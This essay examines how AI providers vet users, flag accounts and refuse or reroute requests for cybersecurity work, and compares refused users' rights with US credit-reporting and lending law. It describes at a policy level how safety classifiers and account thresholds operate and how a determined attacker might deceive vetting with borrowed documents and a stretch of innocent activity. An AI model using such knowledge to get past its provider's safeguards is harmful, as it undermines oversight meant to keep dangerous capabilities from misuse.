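# Contestability and fairness when AI systems refuse users on the basis of trust scores

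## How AI companies decide which users to refuse

Companies that sell access to large AI models increasingly base what a model will do for a user partly on who the user is. They check identity documents, track account activity and sort customers into tiers. Depending on the result, they answer a request in full, send it to a weaker model or refuse the user. The practice has gone furthest in cybersecurity and biology, where a defender and an attacker may send the same request. A *trust metric* is any per-user measure that a provider uses to decide access, whether a numerical score, a tier, a verification status or a count of flags against a threshold. *Contestability* is the practical ability to find out about such a decision and the reasons for it, challenge it and have it changed.

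An undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, describes a refusal from the applicant's side. A security researcher at a large company wanted to use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for research outside work, and applied to Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme through which OpenAI relaxes its cybersecurity restrictions for people it has vetted. Persona, an outside firm that checks identity documents, passed the researcher, but OpenAI's page then displayed the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." The message does not make clear whether OpenAI was unable to confirm who the applicant was or had confirmed it and decided against them. OpenAI's support account replied that staff could neither override the result nor give details about it, and that the programme did not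 allow retries or appeals.

The researcher had some reason for suspecting a bug. The page kept offering another attempt, a colleague on the same team got through after several tries on different devices, and Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the researcher at once. Two other posters, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* and *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, got the same message, although both had passed OpenAI's vetting before. OpenAI acknowledges in its troubleshooting guide that it corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual accounts affected and asked their holders to apply again, without promising approval. The researcher may still have met a bug, an unmet requirement or a deliberate refusal, and had no way to tell which.

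### Judging the request and judging the person

Many refusals don't depend on who is asking. An automated classifier reads the request and blocks it if it looks like, for example, an attempt to build an exploit. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to its Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models. The checks cover everything the model reads, so according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a file or a search result can trigger them even when the user typed nothing objectionable. If a refusal is based only on this content, anyone who sent the same material would get the same answer. The forum researcher's refusal was different because OpenAI was judging the applicant rather than a particular request.

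A June 2026 version of OpenAI's help page on its cybersecurity and biology checks distinguishes two triggers. An additional check can run because of the content of the current request, or because the account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classified as risky. In the second case, the check may run on every request the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to either subject. OpenAI gives no fixed end date because new flags extend the period.

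An account's history, though, consists largely of past judgements about its requests. If a classifier misreads a penetration tester's ordinary work (a *false positive*, meaning a legitimate user or request wrongly treated as dangerous), it will probably misread similar work again, and the errors will count against the account. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post from April, OpenAI could respond to repeated flags by sending all of an account's Codex requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. This would last until the measure lapsed or the user cleared the flags sooner through Trusted Access, which judged the person rather than individual requests.

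Anthropic mixes the two as well. To block fewer legitimate requests, it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards. It does not say what those signals are.

### What the companies look at, and what follows

An individual applying to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and have an account in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Since October 1, 2026, all members, including existing ones, have also needed Advanced Account Security, a set of stricter log-in settings, with at least one physical security key. Passkeys stored on a phone and two TrustKey models do not count. The key is presumably there to stop a thief from taking over a vetted account, and OpenAI learns little from it about what the account's owner intends.

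Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

A user's employer can make access easier or harder to get. The most permissive tiers at both companies are open only to organisations, so working for the right firm can give someone access that no individual document could. But OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts, so a work address can shut someone out of the individual route. One of the forum posters opened a new personal account for this reason, on the advice of OpenAI's support staff, and then failed verification on it.

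OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use, but also "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which has no bearing on danger. OpenAI's policy plan from April, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), similarly describes tiers based on trust, mission need and defensive impact. An honest hobbyist could do poorly on this criterion by protecting too few other people. A denial therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI distrusts the applicant, but the applicant has no way of knowing whether it does.

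The consequences run from a delay to a ban:

- OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs a further check.
- *Rerouting* means answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this by default for Opus 5 and 5.5 in its own apps, with a notice and a label showing which model answered. Users can turn the feature off, and a flagged conversation then pauses.
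- A refusal stops the single request.
- A temporary limit shuts the user out of a model for a period of days.
- Denial of a tier leaves the applicant with the ordinary product and its ordinary refusals.
- A ban closes the account. Anthropic counted 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and 1,700 reversals.

OpenAI's April plan mentions further measures for times of higher risk, among them smaller quotas, forced reauthentication and demotion to a lower tier.

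### Tiers for vetted users

OpenAI began Trusted Access as a pilot on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it an "identity and trust-based framework" and explains that the company considers who is asking because the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. A request to find vulnerabilities in code, for example, could come from a developer who means to patch them or from someone planning a break-in. Anthropic and Google have since built programmes on the same reasoning.

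| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, malware analysis, vulnerability triage |
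| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| Google Fairwind | Governments and other organisations | Finding and patching vulnerabilities, authorised threat simulation |

The effect of a Daybreak tier depends on the model. Without approval, a user gets standard safeguards on OpenAI's general models and no access to its specialised cyber models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models. Only Red changes the safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where Blue users face the same safeguards as users OpenAI has never vetted. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red,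 although a few hold it as exceptions. Approval of the forum researcher's application would therefore not have reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until the user or an administrator enables it.

Anthropic separates users mainly by offering one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to anyone, while Mythos is for applicants whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic introduced the split in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted Mythos 5's safeguards in some areas. This arrangement makes it unusually clear that the model refusing a Fable user can do the task and would do it for someone else.

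How much ordinary users lose depends on the type of work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The company reports only Mythos scores for its two cybersecurity tests, so the size of the loss in cybersecurity, the field that matters most here, is not public.

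Security professionals get access to Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, even the one open to individuals, but higher tiers require much more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access verifies their identity, describes their security work and accepts the terms, and can expect an answer in about two days. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and several other precautions, and must also prove that it does this kind of work. A penetration-testing firm needs only one credential to prove this, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, a client reference or redacted work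 document from the past twelve months, and a business registration at least a year old, so a firm founded ten months ago cannot qualify this way, however good its testers are. For Specialized Access, the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

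Google also restricts its cyber models, but it vets organisations and leaves them to control their own staff's access. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the launch of the Fairwind Program on September 2 with more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company runs background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, and partners may give access only to internal security teams, whose use they must track. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had published no selection criteria when it first held back such a model in July. Google has since made its priority groups public, but it still refers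 to "our criteria" without listing them, and an independent researcher has no evident way to apply.

### Limits that follow a user's activity

Tiers determine access in advance, but OpenAI also withdraws access later, and many of the people this can affect use its models through another company's product. A company that builds a coding assistant on OpenAI's programming interface (API), for instance, can attach a string called `safety_identifier` to each request to show which of its users made it. OpenAI recommends using a hashed (scrambled) email address or user ID, so that it can recognise a returning user without learning their name. Sending the string is optional.

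OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lays out what happens next for models that the company rates as a high or critical cybersecurity risk:

1. Automated systems watch the traffic for signs of suspicious activity.
2. If the activity passes certain thresholds, whose values OpenAI does not give, the company temporarily revokes access to the models. Further requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`.
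3. If the developer supplies a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the developer supplies none, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, and every customer of the product then pays for what one of them did.
4. The limit runs for seven days, and anyone who needs access back sooner can contact support.

OpenAI has agreed not to retain some organisations' data. It applies the same thresholds to these organisations and also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

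A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a harsher general process, which applies to GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. When OpenAI has high confidence that an individual user broke its policies, it blocks that user's identifier completely. At the time of that version, OpenAI was using these individual blocks mainly against risky biological and chemical activity, and it had no way to reverse them.

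A blocked user may never have dealt with OpenAI. The error code goes to the developer's software, so the user learns only what the developer passes on and may not find out which company made the decision. OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

### Whether anyone computes a score

A *trust score* is a trust metric expressed as a number. No public document shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google computes one for each user. OpenAI documents tiers, verification results, flags and thresholds. Anthropic documents tiers and verification results, and refers to account trust signals without defining them. Google documents the vetting of organisations. OpenAI's thresholds imply that it counts or measures something, but it is unknown whether it keeps a running score for each person.

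For an actual score one has to turn to research. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, proposed giving each user a rating $T$ between 0 and 1:

$$T = \eta \cdot AT + (1-\eta) \cdot DT$$

Here $DT$ is "direct interaction trust", which comes from the user's own record with the model, and $AT$ is "authority-verified trust", which comes from outside bodies that vouch for the user. The weight $\eta$ sets how much each one counts. If a top-ranked authority vouches for the user, $\eta$ is 1 and only $AT$ counts. If the authority has a low rank, or the user's average record falls below a set minimum, $\eta$ is 0 and only $DT$ counts.

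The record itself works like this:

$$DT = \frac{a + w \cdot IC + 1}{a + n \cdot b + 2}$$

In this formula, $a$ and $b$ are counts of safe and unsafe messages, with recent ones weighing more. $IC$ measures how closely the current message resembles the user's earlier ones, $w$ is the weight on that resemblance, and an $n$ above 1 makes each unsafe message count more than a safe one. For a user with eight safe and two unsafe messages, an $IC$ of 0.9 and $w = 1$, the result is about 0.83 when $n = 1$ and about 0.62 when $n = 3$. A new user, whose $a$, $b$ and $IC$ are all zero, gets exactly 0.5.

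The outside component draws on attributes such as job title, professional achievements, social reputation and family background, and on whether the user's field matches the question. If $T$ reaches a threshold, the system answers a request that it would otherwise block. For a prompt about making a bomb, Hu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 for less critical information and 0.95 for the most dangerous details.

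In their main test, Hu and colleagues gave the system 520 harmful prompts, 162 of them related to computer science, and set up the users as verified computer scientists. The system followed its access rule well, granting access on 97.53% of the prompts in the users' own field and on 0.83% of the others. A provider would also need to know whether a high score picks out people who will not misuse the answer. The experiment cannot show this, because Hu and colleagues had no access to real user data and invented the profiles, and invented users have no intentions.

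### The comparison with credit

Credit scores are the most familiar numbers of this kind. In the United States, a score usually falls between 300 and 850 and summarizes whether a person has paid on time, how much they owe, and how long they have held accounts. Lenders use it to predict repayment. The data come from a *consumer report*, which US law defines as information about a person that a reporting agency provides for deciding eligibility for credit, insurance or employment, or for certain other purposes. Someone with too little history to support a reliable score has a *thin file*. The newcomer at 0.5 and the ten-month-old testing firm are in roughly the same position.

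The comparison is useful because in both cases a company makes a prediction from records that the person cannot easily see, then uses it to decide what the person can access. Since the 1970s, US law has developed rules on what the person may demand from the company. An *adverse action* is a denial or other unfavourable decision that triggers a duty to notify the person. The notice often contains *reason codes*, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered the score or led to the denial. The person can then open a *dispute*, which challenges the data behind the decision, whereas an *appeal* challenges the decision itself. The law also distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, which is the effect of a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others without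 sufficient justification.

Credit scores and trust scores differ most in what they are used to predict. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays a loan, but an AI company is trying to predict misuse that it may not see and that may happen long after the conversation ends. Most borrowers who default did not plan to, while someone who wants help with an attack may be deceiving the company from the first log-in, using another person's documents and some weeks of innocent activity. Paying bills on time raises a credit score and usually makes the borrower a better risk, but a month of good behaviour does not make an attacker any safer. Lenders also encounter impostors, but they mostly try to catch them with separate fraud checks and use the credit score to rank the remaining applicants.

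## The case for giving refused users the rights of refused borrowers

A US lender that rejects an applicant must notify them, give specific reasons and, if it relied on a credit report, name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then read the file behind the report and dispute any errors. The security researcher whom OpenAI turned away got none of this. Advocates of stronger rights for refused AI users can ask why those users should have to rely on the company's goodwill when borrowers don't.

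### Why fixed rights

The argument rests on the fact that refused people can often identify mistakes that the company refusing them can't see. A lender that refuses a reliable borrower never sees the repayments it would have received, so its records don't show the error. An AI company that refuses an honest penetration tester has the same problem, because the tester gives up or goes elsewhere and the refusal looks like any other. The refused person could often explain the mistake, for example that an unpaid loan belongs to a namesake or that a flagged request was part of a job for a client, but only if they know what the company relied on.

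Proponents want rights and not just a promise of good customer service because a company that can choose when to explain itself has the least reason to do so when its grounds are weak, and a user who doesn't know the grounds can't identify those cases. Reasons are useful to regulators too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes many of the rules for lenders, argued in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the duty to give reasons helps to prevent and expose discrimination, and that applicants can use the reasons to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

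The rights of refused borrowers leave a lender free to set its own standards, keep its formula secret and refuse everyone below its cutoff score, as long as it does not discriminate. An AI company under the same rules could still refuse anyone it judged dangerous.

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale made a general version of this argument in *The Scored Society* (2014). Using credit scoring as a main example, they proposed that people ranked by automated systems should have a meaningful chance to challenge the result. *NCLC Comments to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers* (Wu, 2023), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argued that courts had read the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 statute on credit bureaus and similar agencies, more narrowly than its wording supports. It asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to restore the law's original scope.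 Applying either argument to refused AI users means extending it, because Wu was concerned with data brokers and credit bureaus, and Citron and Pasquale wrote years before companies began vetting the users of language models.

Losing access to a model usually matters less than losing a mortgage, but the FCRA was never only about loans. A staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, lists insurers, employers and landlords among those who use consumer reports to decide whom to accept. A security professional who is refused an unrestricted model that competitors have may also lose more than someone turned down for a store card.

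The FCRA has a procedure for cases where an explanation could be dangerous. An employer must normally give an applicant a copy of a consumer report before acting on it. *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, § 1681b of the U.S. Code, lets a federal agency withhold the copy when it is deciding whether someone may see classified information, if the agency's head finds in writing that disclosure would, for instance, endanger someone's safety or lead to evidence being destroyed. Once the investigation ends, the agency must hand over the report with any classified parts removed and give notice of its decision. A proponent can cite this as evidence that security may justify delaying an explanation without justifying withholding it permanently. However, the exception covers only government agencies, and a senior official has to make the finding. An AI company using a similar exception would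 be judging its own need for secrecy unless someone outside checked it.

### One refused applicant, from the notice to the lawsuit

Suppose someone applies for a credit card, but their file at a credit bureau includes an unpaid loan belonging to another person with the same name, and the lender refuses them. The FCRA governs the bureau's information, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 governs how the lender treats the applicant. The CFPB's Regulation B fills in the details of ECOA.

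ECOA, at 15 U.S.C. § 1691(d), gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The matching part of Regulation B, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, also gives lenders 30 days to send a notice after they close an existing account or worsen its terms. The notice must be in writing, identify the lender and the federal agency that supervises it, and set out the law against discrimination. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the notice orally.

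Under Regulation B, when someone applies for credit through a middleman, the middleman may deliver the notice, but the applicant must learn which lender made the decision. The lender isn't liable for the middleman's failures if it supplied the necessary information accurately and on time and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent such failures. A similar rule would help people who use OpenAI's models through another company's product and who may currently not find out who blocked them. OpenAI would have to give the developer a notice that names OpenAI, and the developer would pass it on to the user.

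The lender can send its reasons with the notice or tell the applicant that they may request the reasons, in which case the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B explicitly rules out answering that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant did not reach the required score.

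Telling refused borrowers only that their score was too low is inadequate, because that is true of every applicant below the cut-off and adds nothing to the refusal. The borrowers still don't know whether to look for an error, pay off a credit card or wait a year. A regulator comparing two refused applicants couldn't tell from this answer whether the lender had treated them alike. If an AI company told a user only that their trust level was too low, the user would know just as little.

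The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If the lender scores an application and then has a person review it, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

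If the rule about stages had applied to OpenAI, the forum researcher would have learned the answer to their main question, whether the problem was the identity check or the account. A lender with the same two stages would have had to disclose which one the applicant failed and the particular factor within it. Google's unexplained reference to "our criteria" resembles the appeal to internal standards that Regulation B rejects.

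Still, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. An AI company could likewise cite "recent account activity", and the user might have little idea which of several hundred requests it meant. The CFPB argued in guidance it has since withdrawn that such broad labels break the rule.

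Because the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also requires it to disclose the credit score it used, the range of possible scores, the date of the score and who supplied it (15 U.S.C. § 1681m). It must list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them. This list doesn't replace the reasons ECOA requires. An applicant with a good score might be refused because of a low income, and the factors behind the score would then explain very little. Finally, the lender must give the bureau's name, address and telephone number, and tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

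The applicant can now ask the bureau for the file and discover the namesake's loan in it. *Disclosures to consumers*, § 1681g of the U.S. Code, requires the bureau to disclose all the information in the file, the sources of that information (with a narrow exception) and the companies that obtained a report in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. Under § 1681j, the copy is free if the applicant asks within 60 days of receiving the lender's notice.

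Section 1681g of the FCRA gives people the right to see their file, but it does not require a bureau to include "risk scores or predictors" in it. A separate provision lets people obtain their credit scores, usually for a fee, but it covers only scores that lenders use to predict how someone will handle credit. It would not cover a score predicting whether someone will misuse an AI model. If Congress applied the FCRA to AI companies word for word, users would therefore have a right to see their data but not their trust scores.

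### Disputes and lawsuits

The applicant can then dispute the entry. *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, § 1681i of the U.S. Code, gives the bureau 30 days to investigate free of charge, or up to 45 if the applicant sends relevant information during that time. The bureau must notify whoever reported the loan within five business days of receiving the dispute. It must correct or delete the entry if it finds it inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it. After the investigation, the bureau has five business days to send the applicant the results and a revised report. The process can take a little over five weeks, or about seven and a half with the extension.

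If nobody can show that the loan belongs to the applicant, the bureau must remove it from the file, even if the applicant hasn't proved that it belongs to someone else. The bureau can restore it only if the lender that reported it certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then notify the applicant within five business days. The applicant can also ask the bureau to tell companies that received the old report in the past six months about the removal. If the bureau keeps the entry, the applicant can add a short statement to the file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps the applicant write it. The bureau can dismiss a dispute as frivolous, but it must give its reasons.

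Even after a correction, the card company does not have to reconsider. The applicant can apply again with a better file and may well succeed, but neither statute provides an appeal against the original refusal. Credit law therefore supports two parts of contestability well, learning the grounds and correcting the data, but does little to help applicants get the decision changed.

That weakness would be a bigger problem for AI users than for borrowers. The entries in a credit file are mostly facts reported by others, such as a missed payment, and those reports can be wrong. An AI company's file may consist largely of its own classifier's assessments. An entry that reads "request flagged as high risk on May 3" is accurate as long as the classifier did flag the request, even if the flag was a mistake. The misjudged penetration tester could dispute the entry under a right copied from § 1681i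 and be told that the record was correct. To be of much use, the right would have to cover whether the flag was justified, which would make it partly a right of appeal.

The credit deadlines would also need to change. They allow 30 days for giving reasons and another 30 for handling a dispute, so a user under one of OpenAI's seven-day limits could get access back before learning why they had lost it. Longer measures, such as a ban or a rejected application, fit these deadlines better.

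If the lender never gives its reasons, the applicant can sue under ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* lists the remedies as actual damages plus punitive damages of up to $10,000, and a successful applicant can also recover legal costs. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The applicant generally has five years to sue. An inadvertent error in a notice, including one caused by a computer malfunction, is not a violation, but the lender must correct it as soon as possible. The fault in OpenAI's verification process would probably have qualified for this exception under a similar rule.

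A bureau that wilfully ignores an applicant's dispute is liable under § 1681n of the FCRA for the applicant's actual damages or for an amount between $100 and $1,000. The court can add punitive damages and legal fees. It is harder to sue a lender for failing to send a notice the FCRA requires. Section 1681m rules out private lawsuits for failure to comply with "this section", which, read literally, includes the ordinary refusal notice, and leaves enforcement to government agencies. Anyone drafting rights for AI users would have to decide whether to copy this arrangement, since users' right to notice would then depend on an agency's interest in enforcing it.

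### How credit law treats a partial refusal

AI companies often give users less than they asked for, and credit law has rules for lenders who do the same. ECOA's definition of adverse action includes a refusal to lend "in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested". Under Regulation B, a lender that offers a smaller loan must send the applicant a notice within 90 days of the offer, unless the applicant accepts the loan.

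Rerouting a user to a weaker model resembles a lender's counteroffer. A user who keeps working with the weaker model could look like a borrower who accepted less, and would then have no claim to reasons. The FCRA partly protects borrowers in this position. When a lender uses a consumer report to set terms materially worse than the best ones it offers to a substantial proportion of its customers, § 1681m(h) requires a notice even if the lender approves the loan. The notice must state that the terms depend on a consumer report and include the score and the key factors. The equivalent for a rerouted user would be a notice that the account's history had affected which model answered. Anthropic already shows users that it has switched models, so it would only need to add this information when the account's history played a part.

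### The guidance that the CFPB withdrew

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. On this view, a lender that can't explain a model's refusals can't lawfully use the model to refuse people. This was the agency's official position until 2025.

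In the 2023 circular, the CFPB took the position that lenders using artificial intelligence break the law if they tick the closest box on its sample form and that box is not the real reason for their decision. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit line because of where they shop would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. Had this guidance applied to AI companies, it would have ruled out "recent account activity" as an answer.

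The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* has dozens of entries with that date, including a circular on how thoroughly bureaus must investigate disputes, an advisory opinion on disclosing files and a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring.

The withdrawal did not remove the duties. The circulars were statements of policy, and the 2023 one included a disclaimer that it imposed no legal requirements. The duty to give specific reasons remains in § 1691(d) of ECOA, which has no exception for complicated models. Under Regulation B, lenders still can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. The regulation's commentary, which was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026, requires lenders to disclose the actual factors, even when an applicant wouldn't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. The FCRA's rules on scores, files and disputes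 are also set by statute. A 2026 rule changed how Regulation B treats disparate impact, but that concerns discrimination, not the duty to explain a refusal.

Lenders lost a fairly precise warning of how the CFPB would read the law. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the statute and the commentary. I expect the main conclusion, that complexity is no excuse, to hold up better than the examples. The examples depend on how specific a lender's reasons must be, and a lender can now argue for a lower standard without contradicting the agency's published view.

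### Whether the law already covers AI trust metrics

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) almost certainly doesn't require AI companies to give specific reasons to users whose requests a model refuses. It applies to creditors, and it defines credit as the right to defer payment. An AI company might be a creditor when it decides which business customers can use a model first and pay later, but refusing to write an exploit for someone has nothing to do with deferring payment.

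The FCRA is a closer call because its definitions reach beyond lending. Under § 1681a of the U.S. Code, a consumer reporting agency's report can cover a person's character, general reputation or personal characteristics as well as their finances. Besides credit, insurance and employment, the permitted purposes include a business transaction that the person started and a review of whether an account holder still meets the account's terms. An application for Trusted Access looks like such a transaction, and a check on an account's flags looks like such a review. The definition of adverse action is similarly broad and could well cover a rejected application or a ban.

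The difficulty is that a consumer reporting agency, by definition, assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties. When OpenAI counts the flags on an account and limits the account on that basis, it supplies nothing to anyone else. The statute also excludes any report that contains only information about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". A company's record of what a customer typed into its own product is a clear example. Sharing that record with another company under the same ownership is excluded too.

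So the FCRA doesn't cover the internal trust metrics that matter most to users, for two separate reasons, and calling them scores would not change that. It also protects only individuals, while the higher access tiers (Daybreak Red, Red Team Access and Fairwind) are open only to organisations. ECOA would be the better model for those tiers because it also covers companies that apply for credit. Regulation B gives businesses with revenue of up to $1 million roughly the same rights as individuals, and larger businesses can get written reasons if they ask within 60 days.

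### Identity vendors and shared lists

An outside identity check comes closer to falling under the statute. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, which evaluates information about individuals for other companies. If either company uses Persona's result to help decide whether someone gets access, Persona is arguably supplying a consumer report.

Persona could reasonably reply that confirming that a passport is genuine and matches a face may not bear on anyone's character or reputation. It is uncertain whether a court would count a bare identity match as information about personal characteristics. Persona could also reasonably describe the result as its own experience with the person who submitted the passport, but the exclusion for first-hand experience would not apply if the result also drew on other companies' records, such as a shared history of suspected fraud. The answer could therefore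 depend on which checks the AI company buys.

Wu complains that all three national credit bureaus sell products containing financial information that they claim are outside the FCRA, and that Experian draws at least some of that information from its main credit reporting database. If companies at the centre of the credit reporting system take that position, an identity vendor is unlikely to accept voluntarily that the FCRA covers it.

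Even a ruling against Persona would not have helped the forum researcher much. Persona had passed the researcher, and OpenAI owes a notice under § 1681m only if it based the refusal at least partly on information in a consumer report. Under such a ruling, a user who failed Persona's check would learn that Persona had supplied the report, and could get a free copy and dispute any errors. They still would not get OpenAI's specific reasons, because the duty to give those comes from ECOA. The FCRA requires a list of key factors only where the company used a credit score.

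The legal position would change considerably if AI companies pooled their flags. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a shared database of banned users, and each checked it before accepting a new applicant. The statute covers organisations that assemble such information for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis", so being non-profit would not exempt the consortium. The exclusion for first-hand experience would still protect each company when it reported its own bans, but it would not protect the database, which would be passing one company's experience on to another.

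The database's operator would then probably have much the same duties to people as a credit bureau. A company that refused someone because of an entry would have to notify the person and name the database, and the person could see the entry and dispute it. If the company that made the original flag had deleted the conversation, it might be unable to verify the flag, and the operator would have to remove it. The companies could try to avoid these duties by sharing only descriptions of attacks, without identifying anyone. That would make the FCRA less likely to apply, but it would also make the database much less useful for recognising a banned user under a new account.

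There is good reason for the law to treat a shared list differently from one company's own flags, because a mistake in a shared list could shut a user out of all the leading models at once, not just one company's. But a user who depends on a product built on one company's model may have no practical alternative if that company alone refuses them, and the FCRA does not account for this.

OpenAI's arrangement with developers over blocked users is an awkward intermediate case, because information from one company affects whether another will accept a customer. OpenAI could answer that it is reporting its own experience with the user's requests, and that it collects the information to protect its models, not to supply reports. Those answers are probably sufficient, although a user who has dealt only with the developer might dispute having had any "transactions or experiences" with OpenAI.

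### What the FTC can do

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not the FCRA applies. An AI company that promised human reviews of every ban but didn't carry them out would be an obvious target. The 2023 circular cites a close parallel from credit, the FTC's 2008 suit against CompuCredit, which alleged that the company had cut customers' credit lines for behaviour such as shopping at pawn shops and visiting nightclubs. The FTC's power can deter false statements and some harmful practices, but it gives a refused user no file, no deadline and no personal right to an explanation. A company that openly reserves the right to refuse people without giving reasons is also harder to accuse of deception.

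### The two refusals compared

The AI column covers duties under ECOA and the FCRA, together with what the companies do voluntarily.

| Right | Refused borrower | Refused AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | Usually in writing, within 30 days of a completed application | Generally no duty; companies choose which messages, emails or labels to send |
| Specific reasons | With the notice, or within 30 days of a request made within 60 days | No duty; OpenAI's support account would not give details of a failed application |
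| The score | The credit score used, with its range, date and source | No duty, and no public evidence that a per-user score exists |
| Key factors in the score | Up to four, or five if recent inquiries are among them | No duty |
| Name of the decision-maker when a middleman is involved | Required | No duty; a developer may pass on nothing |
| Copy of the file | Free on request within 60 days of the notice | Only for a consumer report from an outside agency, which may not include an identity check |
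| Dispute over the data | Free, with a decision in 30 to 45 days | Only for data in an outside agency's file |
| Appeal against the decision | No right; the applicant can reapply | No right; Anthropic accepts appeals against bans, while OpenAI's support account ruled them out for Trusted Access |
| Lawsuit | Under ECOA for missing reasons, and under the FCRA for a mishandled dispute | None under ECOA; under the FCRA only where an outside agency mishandles a file or dispute |
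| Rights for organisations | Reasons under ECOA, but no file or dispute rights under the FCRA | None |

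## The case for leaving the decision to the company

Most entries in the AI column of that comparison are "no duty", and there is a serious case for keeping them that way. On this view, an AI company should decide whom to serve, how much to explain and whether to hear an appeal. The law should also restrict only conduct it forbids to every business, such as fraud or racial discrimination. One argument for this is security, because an explanation may help a dangerous person more than an honest one. Another is freedom of contract, because a private company that turns someone away has not denied them anything it owed them. Many people accept both arguments, although the two are less compatible than they seem.

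### What an attacker learns from a reason

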